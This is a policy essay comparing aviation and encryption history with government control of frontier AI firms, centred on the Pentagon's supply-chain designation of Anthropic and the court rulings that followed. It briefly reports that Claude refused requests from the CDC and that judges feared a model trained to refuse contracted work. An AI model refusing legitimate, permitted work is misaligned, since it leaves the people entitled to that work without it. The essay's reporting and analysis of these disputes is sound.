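The fifth feature, the type of harm, limits what this history can show about AI. Encryption mainly shields its user from the state. Governments wanted to control it because it can help a terrorist or an enemy army, but it doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Police who cannot read a gang's messages can still arrest the gang. By letting encryption spread, the US government gave up access to some information but kept its superiority in force. A government could reasonably accept that loss and still refuse to tolerate the power to harm that Thompson and Smith have in mind.

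## Aviation, in private hands under state licence

Unlike encryption, aircraft can kill people directly. By the early 1930s many politicians and military officers believed that bombers could defeat a country within days, and that airliners could serve as bombers. Most governments nevertheless let private companies build and fly aircraft. They kept armed aircraft for themselves and required a licence for almost everything else.

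### The patent pool of 1917

The Wright brothers made the first powered, controlled flight in December 1903 with their own money. Nine days earlier, a rival machine that had received $50,000 from the US War Department fell into the Potomac River.

The Wright brothers patented their method of keeping an aircraft level by twisting its two wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a builder of racing motorcycles, used hinged flaps instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909 and won in 1914, but he then changed his controls slightly, so their company had to sue again. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) reports that Wright-Martin, the successor to the brothers' company, later demanded $1,000 for every aircraft anyone built, and that some manufacturers hesitated to accept military orders for fear of a lawsuit.

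In January 1917, with war approaching, the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement. A government research committee proposed that the manufacturers share their patents. Wright-Martin held out for large royalties until Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take over the patents. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, Wright-Martin and Curtiss received government contracts worth millions of dollars as soon as they agreed.

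Members of the pool could use one another's patents on airframes, though not on engines. They paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association that ran the pool. Neither company could collect more than $2 million in total. Arbitrators decided inventors' claims for royalties on anything new, and nobody could appeal their decisions to a court. The pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department had it dissolved as a restraint on competition.

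Historians disagree about whether the patents had done any harm. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that officials invented the problem to get the patents cheaply. In Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), they point out that the Wright company never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after it won in court. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers, Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), agrees that there is little solid evidence against the patents, although the United States was certainly far behind Europe by 1917. Whoever is right, this was soft nationalisation on a small scale. In about six months, the government rewrote the terms on which two companies held their most valuable property, without buying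 either company.

The war then made the government almost the only customer. American companies built 49 aircraft in 1914 and 14,000 in 1918, most of them to European designs (Mowery, 2015, *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*). By the day after the armistice, officials had cancelled 89% of the 23,621 aircraft still on order, and in 1922 the companies built only 263 for the military. Because the government had so much power over the companies' income, it had little need to own them.

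### Sovereign skies and licensed machines

Sir Frederick Sykes, who ran Britain's air staff in 1918 and then its civil aviation department, thought that perhaps only gunpowder had changed war as much as aviation in so short a time. In *Aviation in Peace and War*, he also listed civil aviation as a factor in national security. The victorious governments had reached a similar view by 1919, when they signed the Paris Convention on air navigation.

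Lawyers had argued before the war about whether the air should be free to all, like the high seas. The convention settled the matter by giving each state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. Its other rules built on that one:

1. Every aircraft had to be on the register of one country, and only that country's citizens or companies could own it. A company qualified only if its chairman and at least two-thirds of its directors were also citizens.
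2. An aircraft that flew abroad needed a certificate that it was safe to fly, and its crew needed licences.
3. Foreign civil aircraft could cross a country in peacetime, but the government could close areas for military reasons and inspect any aircraft when it landed or took off.
4. They could not carry weapons or explosives, and a government could restrict cameras.
5. Military aircraft could not enter another country without special permission.

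The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. For several years anyone there could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a federal licence. Congress ended this with the *Air Commerce Act* (1926), which provided for periodic examinations of pilots and airworthiness ratings for aircraft. The Secretary of Commerce could accept reports from qualified private examiners instead of using his own staff. *Must Register Planes*, a newspaper report, gives the penalty for flying without the right certificates as $500.

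The industry had asked for this law. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation today, business leaders believed that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal action. Passengers and insurers had little reason to trust an unlicensed machine. The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* explains that Congress gave the job of regulating aviation to the Department of Commerce because so much of the industry carried mail and passengers.

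Licences could keep bad aircraft from flying, but airmail contracts did more to create a good industry. In 1925 Congress opened the mail routes to private companies on generous terms. From 1930 the government paid for space on the aircraft rather than the weight of the mail, so an airline earned money even when it carried few letters. The government paid more for aircraft with several engines, a radio and navigation equipment, and so helped fund better aircraft that it did not own. Mowery credits these payments with helping to bring about the modern airliners of the 1930s, including the Douglas DC-3.

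In February 1934, after allegations that officials had shared out the mail routes unfairly, President Roosevelt cancelled the private airlines' contracts and ordered the army to fly the mail. Its pilots had little training in flying at night or in bad weather, and about a dozen airmen died. Private airlines were carrying the mail again within months. Congress then made them compete on price and forced aircraft manufacturers to sell the airlines they owned.

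### Airliners as bombers

In 1922 the retired British officer P. R. C. Groves warned readers of *The Times* that the next war would open with thousands of bombers attacking cities and factories. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces how this idea of a "knock-out blow" spread. Its believers expected millions of civilian casualties and a British surrender within days or weeks. In November 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech, he spoke favourably, though with little hope, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

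Baldwin linked the two because disarmament alone might have made things worse. If every country scrapped its bombers, the one with the most airliners could improvise the strongest air force. Groves had pointed out that Britain's airlines were weaker than those across the Channel. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, but Germany had a large airline.

At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, France, Spain and other governments proposed an international air force or international control of civil aviation. Under the most ambitious schemes, as summarised by Zaidi (2021) in *Technological Internationalism*, countries would hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, which would run its own air force and airline. National governments could keep only light aircraft.

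Campaigners in Britain worked out the details. Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, wanted about a thousand fighters to police Europe, costing no more than a fifth of what European governments were spending on their air forces. He did not want the League's force to have bombers, because once national air forces were gone it would only have to shoot down converted airliners, which would be much worse than its fighters. To stop a great power from seizing the force, he would base it in small countries and choose its chief of staff from one of them. Another group designed World Airways, a single corporation that would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome. It would sell shares to the public and be barred from insuring its property against war, so that ordinary investors everywhere would lose money if war broke out.

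These plans failed for several reasons. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at Britain's Air Ministry, doubted that any nation would let the League decide when to go to war, and he thought Europe would have to become a federation first. Conservatives did not want foreigners to control an industry that Britain might need in wartime. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist, objected that a League air force could do little against a surprise attack except devastate the attacker's people. At Geneva, Britain wanted to keep some bombers to control its colonies. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference faded away in 1934.

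The plans became harder to carry out as they became more urgent. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would never join. L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore, calculated that the League would need about 3,000 aircraft to outmatch the largest national air force. George Orwell made the most basic objection in 1941: none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to world control of the air. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy soon ran into the same difficulty.

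Zaidi finds traces of the idea in Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, under which members were to keep air force units ready for joint action, but no UN air force ever existed. At a conference on civil aviation in Chicago in late 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed an international body to own and operate the main air routes. The other governments rejected the proposal and agreed on the Chicago Convention, which still governs international flight.

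The Chicago Convention kept each country's sovereignty over its airspace and applies only to civil aircraft. It treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft, which may not enter another country without its permission. The classification depends on an aircraft's use rather than its design, so a Boeing 737 carrying tourists is a civil aircraft, while the P-8, the version the US Navy flies to hunt submarines, is a state aircraft.

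The fear of the 1930s proved partly right. The German Junkers 52, best known as an airliner, dropped bombs in the Spanish Civil War. But the knock-out blow never came. German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians during the Second World War, and Holman notes that the war showed aircraft could not bring victory by themselves. Experts and politicians of every party had been wrong to believe that the bomber would be decisive. If governments had seized every airline in 1932 because of that forecast, they would have been responding to a much smaller danger than they thought. The forecasters could reply that two aircraft with atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, so they had been wrong mainly about the date. Even then, governments monopolised atomic bombs but not aircraft.

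### France buys its aircraft makers

France came closer to nationalising aviation. In August 1936 its new left-wing government passed a law allowing it to take over companies making military equipment. The air minister, Pierre Cot, merged most of the country's makers of military airframes into six regional companies and took a majority of the shares in each. Several former owners, including Marcel Bloch and Henry Potez, stayed on as managers. Most engine makers remained private.

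The French government nationalised aircraft firms because many voters believed that arms companies profited from war and encouraged it, and because the ministry wanted to reorganise an industry of small, old-fashioned workshops. It was not afraid that a manufacturer would defy it. Output stayed low until 1938, and critics blamed nationalisation. But the air force had also ordered few aircraft, and manufacturers were still learning to build modern metal ones. Production rose quickly once the government placed large orders and paid for new machinery, though too late for the battle of 1940. Because several causes overlapped, the case cannot show whether state ownership helped or hurt.

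Britain and the United States rearmed without following France. The British government paid for new "shadow factories" and had car companies such as Austin run them, and the American government built many aircraft plants in the same way during the war. Britain did take over one failing manufacturer, Short Brothers, in 1943. Many governments also came to own their national airlines, which they later sold. They owned them mostly because the routes lost money and a national airline brought prestige. Fear of private air power explains very little of this state ownership.

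### When a civilian machine becomes a weapon

On 11 September 2001 nineteen hijackers seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Diplomats had discussed the danger of airliners seventy years earlier, though they had imagined a government converting its fleet rather than a few passengers taking over a flight. Noahpinion's claim that the world had not realised how destructive airliners could be therefore needs some qualification.

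The FAA ordered every civil aircraft in American airspace to land, and about 4,500 did so, most of them within two and a half hours. Over the following months the government required stronger cockpit doors, and Congress created a federal agency to screen passengers, a job that airlines had given to private contractors. To keep the airlines in business under their private owners, Congress also offered them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

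That response was possible because airliners, unlike small drones, are large, few and dependent on airports. Since 2015 the FAA has required owners to register all but the lightest drones, and most registered drones must now broadcast their position. Noahpinion suggests that governments controlled drones early more because they were a nuisance and threatened privacy than because governments feared assassinations. These rules do little to stop people who ignore them. Just before Christmas 2018, reports of drones near the runway closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day, and the police never found out who was responsible.

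Drones have also become serious weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid more than a hundred small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases, one of them in Siberia. That was a state operation, but many of the parts in such drones are ordinary commercial products, and Mexican drug cartels already drop explosives from drones. Governments have responded with jammers, no-fly zones and orders for more drones of their own. None has found a way to keep drones out of private hands, and few have tried, because farmers, surveyors and film crews use them too. Drones have made a capable state's superiority in force more expensive to maintain, but so far no private user has become strong enough with drones alone to threaten it.

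### One aircraft at a time

Aviation resembles AI in having a large civilian market and the ability to do harm directly, two of the five features that separate AI from earlier technologies. It resembles AI less closely in its funding. Private inventors began the industry, but Mowery calculates that the US Defense Department paid for almost three-quarters of its research and development between 1945 and 1982. Boeing's first successful jet airliner, the 707, shared much of its development cost with a military tanker. The US government has less hold over privately funded AI companies than it had over Boeing.

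The biggest differences are in physical inputs and copying. Aircraft never depended on one scarce material like enriched uranium, and manufacturers could copy each other's designs. But every copy was another large machine that needed an engine and somewhere to land. This let the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) regulate aircraft through three certificates. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate approves the factory's ability to build it correctly, and an airworthiness certificate approves one particular aircraft. A regulator can therefore ground a design or a single machine. In 1931, before the Act, the government barred a type of Fokker airliner from carrying passengers after one crashed and killed the football coach Knute Rockne. Boeing and Douglas hurried to design replacements, one of which led to the DC-3.

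In March 2019 regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes killed 346 people. They could locate all of the nearly 400 aircraft in service. The crashes also exposed a weakness of licensing, because the FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the safety assessment. US regulators have been able to rely on private examiners since 1926, and doing so is hard to avoid when a company understands its product better than they do.

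A government could test an AI model before release, much as the FAA approves a type of aircraft. The third certificate has no good equivalent, because a copy of a model's weights has no registration number and inspectors can't see when someone starts running it. A model that runs only on its developer's or a cloud company's computers is a partial exception. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in effect grounded a fleet. Nobody could do that to an open-weight model or a stolen copy, which in this respect are more like drones than airliners.

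Governments could also risk leaving airliners in private hands because military aircraft were better at fighting. Noel Baker had counted on this when he proposed to police Europe with fighters, and by the end of the 1930s no airline's fleet could have survived a battle with a modern air force. Today American companies even own retired fighter jets, which they fly without live weapons as mock enemies in military training. No government is known to have an AI model with a similar advantage over the companies' best models.

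## How governments have acted towards frontier AI firms

An army that wants a frontier model has to get it from a developer, usually on the developer's terms. Much government action towards AI firms since 2025 has aimed to change those terms. The US government's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it led to the release of internal emails and two court rulings with opposite results.

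### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Department of War used a special version, Claude Gov, under a looser policy than the public one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing them.

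At first the department did not object. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. They came into conflict that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

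Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements, but until recently it lacked the staff to read millions of them. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

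The department argued that its commanders and the law should settle such questions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and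 too important to do without.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered its designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and rent Anthropic much of its computing power.

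Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. The designation relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote the memorandum after the two announcements it was meant to justify. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

### Why two laws gave two outcomes

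Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Its challenge to the designation under section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces came before Judge Lin in San Francisco. Its challenge to the other designation, made under section 4713, which Congress added to the title on public contracts in 2018, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

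| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, against the government | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |

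Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term, which she thought was unrelated to sabotage. Michael's memorandum had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it has no access to a model once the department is running it, and that it can replace the model only by supplying a new one, which the department tests first. The government produced nothing to contradict this evidence. By the time of the ruling, it had dropped most of the memorandum's argument and relied mainly on a loss of trust.

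The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the department had broken its own rules. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael. The government called these errors harmless. Judge Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had followed the procedure.

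Judge Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. No one had called Anthropic a risk in the two years its restrictions had been in place, and Michael had complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers replied that officials would hardly have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion because, in her view, the record showed that the government might have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

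She described the department as free to choose its suppliers and did not say it must buy Claude. She objected to everything beyond that choice, above all the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

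Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September. They read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes Anthropic's later petition. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intentions. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would train a future version to refuse work the department considered necessary and covered by its contract.

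The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. She did not think the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk covered Anthropic.

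Differences in the wording of the two laws and in what each court reviewed explain much of the split. Lin reviewed the formal designation along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which contained the angriest language and the broadest bans. The appeals judges reviewed a narrower exclusion from the department's own work and said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions.

But the judges also weighed some of the same facts differently. In 2025, for example, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin regarded this as a technical problem, because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the refusals. The majority in Washington treated refusals of government tasks as evidence that the company's restrictions could hinder official work.

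Both sides have a reasonable point about trust. At a hearing in July, according to Fortune (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them properly. If so, testing a new version may not reveal everything its developer has trained it to do. Lin answered that the same is true of every company's models, so opacity cannot make Anthropic especially dangerous.

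Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues against Lin's ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that courts should review national security claims, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, but a less convincing one for stopping every defence contractor from using Claude in its work for the department, especially without first asking Anthropic to respond.

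### An exclusion with exceptions

After the two rulings, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for it. But the appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic estimates that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

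On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. The company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could be applied to every government contractor. The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied in November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026).

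Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full D.C. Circuit to agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because the court has overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

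Michael has not softened his position on Anthropic. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, he told CNBC that its models were "definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is a much wider objection than the one before the courts, where the dispute was about two uses. It is unclear whether he was describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms or a new disagreement.

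The government has continued to want Anthropic's technology. The military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to the same report. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The government may have treated Mythos differently because the department could replace Claude with a competitor's model for most purposes, whereas nobody else was offering anything like Mythos in April.

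### Other American measures, ranked by control

The designation regulates what the government buys. Other measures affect what AI companies release, who can use their products and who might own the companies. The table lists the measures by how much control they give the government over the companies, from least to most, followed by two proposals.

| Measure | What the government gains | Is it binding? |
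|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | An official to coordinate policy | Creates no duties for companies by itself |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Promises about internal controls and audits | No |
| Executive order, June 2026 | A look at new models before release | No |
| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Exclusion of a supplier from defence work | Yes, under the September ruling |
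| Restriction of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | A decision about who may use a commercial product | Yes, but it lasted only a few weeks |
| Equity stakes | Money, and possibly votes | Proposal |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | A study of options, including nationalisation | Proposal |

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported. A president can tell federal agencies to work together under such an official, but he needs a law from Congress to give the official new powers over private companies. Choosing the intelligence director rather than, say, the commerce secretary suggests that the White House sees frontier AI mainly as a security matter.

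Five days earlier, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A listed company could still face a claim for misleading investors if it told them it was following the accord when it wasn't.

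The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models. Officials who see a model early can warn hospitals and banks about the flaws the model finds, or decide that they want to restrict it. The order does not let them block a model, and a developer that skips the review breaks no law. Amodei has called for regulation that would cover every American frontier developer, which would remove any advantage a company might gain by refusing review.

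Later that month, the government went well beyond requests and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company responded by switching the models off for everybody. The order resembles a rule in American export law under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Officials once applied export law to encryption with little success, because anyone could copy the software. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic rented, so the company could stop providing them. This order went further than any other measure in the table, because it interfered with civilian customers as well as with the state's own purchases. But it only stopped Anthropic from selling the models and did not give them to the government.

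How much control a government gets from owning shares depends on the rights attached to them. In August 2025 the US government paid billions of dollars for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it gained little influence because it accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government received a single "golden share" without paying for it. The share has no claim on profits but gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants.

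Anthropic's founders and its trust hold most of the company's voting power, so a government that bought ordinary shares would gain almost no say in how it is run. Senator Sanders's proposal goes further by including votes and board seats. Neither his plan nor Trump's suggestion that the government might take stakes in AI companies has become law.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, published a draft AI law that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. The department would also prepare options for Congress, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely. The idea comes from a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Both texts would order officials to study nationalisation, but neither would carry it out. Congress has not yet ordered such a study.

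### Soft nationalisation and what lies beyond it

None of these measures amounts to state ownership, but several together could leave a company's managers with few important decisions to make. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis considered full nationalisation unlikely and predicted that the US government would instead add controls over AI labs as its security concerns grew.

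The line between ordinary regulation and soft nationalisation is unclear, but one useful sign is whether the state can make a company do something or only forbid it to do things. Governments license and inspect banks and forbid them to lend recklessly, but officials do not normally tell them whom to lend to, and hardly anyone would describe banks as nationalised. By that test, the restriction of Fable 5 was strict regulation. Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do, would have gone further, because it would have forced Anthropic to work for the military on the government's terms.

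It is doubtful whether the act would have let him do that. Its main power lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before any others. But the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, since it had included them in every version of its defence policy. If the government had wanted a model without trained refusals, Anthropic could have said that it did not make one. The government might have replied that a seller's terms cover matters such as price and delivery, not which missions an army may carry out. No court has settled the question, because Hegseth never used the act.

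The government's power to collect information under the act is less controversial. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used this power to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

The original 1950 act also let the president requisition property for defence, but Congress let this power expire in 1953. By then the Supreme Court had decided the most important case on whether a president can seize a company without such a law.

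In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government. The companies complied but sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

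Courts today rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

1. It is greatest when Congress has authorised his action.
2. It is uncertain when Congress has said nothing.
3. It is weakest when he acts against what Congress wants.

Truman was in the weakest position. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Congress had passed such a law during the Second World War, and the government took over dozens of plants before the law expired.

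A president who seized an AI company on his own authority would therefore probably lose in court, even in wartime. He might try to rely on a 1948 law, still in force, that lets the government take over a plant if its owner refuses to fill certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. The law refers to "articles or materials" and to plants, mines and other facilities. Congress had factories in mind, and nobody knows whether a court would treat a model's weights as an article or a rented data centre as a plant.

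Congress could nationalise an AI company by passing a law and paying the owners fair compensation, as the Fifth Amendment requires. That would be very expensive. Reports of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading differ, but all put it above $1 trillion, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year.

The steel case also shows how quickly courts can act. A district judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure, and the Supreme Court followed within eight weeks of it. Sawyer could then give the mills back. A government that had seized a model's weights could return the computers just as easily, but the owner could not know whether officials had kept a copy.

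### How China steers private developers

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies too. The Chinese government has more ways to influence them than the US government has to influence American developers, and it faces much less resistance from courts. It also publishes less about what it does, so much of the evidence comes from foreign analysts and from journalists citing anonymous sources.

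Licensing is the clearest part of China's control over AI firms. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public has generally needed to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A technical standard issued in 2024 explains how to prepare. Among other tests, the company must assemble at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should answer, so that the model can't pass by refusing everything. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Chinese officials can keep a model from the public, whereas American officials can only ask to see it before release.

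The Chinese state also influences what hardware developers use. Local governments subsidise computing power for AI companies, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips. Such pressure can slow a company down. According to the *Financial Times*, officials encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train a new model on chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company, but the training runs kept failing. DeepSeek went back to American Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. The government's effort to do without American chips had conflicted with its aim of having the best models.

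The Communist Party gives Chinese officials a third way to influence companies. Firms with three or more party members generally have to let them form a party branch, and large technology companies have party committees. State-backed investors have also bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The ByteDance stake included a seat on the subsidiary's board, which makes it somewhat like the golden share in US Steel. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports.

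Managers who need officials' goodwill to get a licence, cheap computing power and permission to travel have good reasons to cooperate before anyone gives an order. This makes the state's influence hard to measure, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a Chinese company that agrees with a government policy was persuaded, pressured or already planning to do the same thing. No Chinese developer has challenged the military in open court as Anthropic has, so there is no Chinese ruling comparable to Lin's 59-page one.

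China's behavior is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the view that states cannot leave frontier AI in private hands. Its government has unusually strong control over its companies and could probably stop them from publishing their weights, yet it has let several of them release powerful open-weight models. Chinese leaders may think that these models win foreign users and weaken American companies. They may also think that the models are not yet dangerous enough to keep secret.

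### The final say without ownership

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has taken ownership of a frontier developer, but each has claimed the final say over certain matters. The US government has claimed it over how the armed forces use a model and, for a few weeks, over whether foreigners could use two models. The Chinese government's claims include what a chatbot may tell the public. This is closer to an authorisation monopoly than to exclusive possession, and it covers only some uses.

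The Anthropic dispute is weaker support for Thompson's argument than it first appears. He treated it as an early clash between a state and a company whose power might one day rival the army's. But the department responded by removing Claude from its systems, which it would be unlikely to do if it considered Claude a decisive weapon. The removal makes more sense if officials thought Claude was useful but replaceable and wanted to discourage other suppliers from making similar demands. Lin's finding that the government was punishing criticism suggests an even less strategic motive.

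Thompson could answer that the models of early 2026 were not yet decisive, so the dispute could not test his prediction. The government's response to Mythos is better evidence, because Mythos was much harder to replace. Officials accepted briefings, negotiated with a company they had blacklisted and, at least for a time, let their agencies use the model on the company's terms. They did not try to seize it. This could be a step towards firmer control, as the order restricting Mythos 5 two months later suggests. It could also mean that a government becomes more willing to bargain the more it needs a company.

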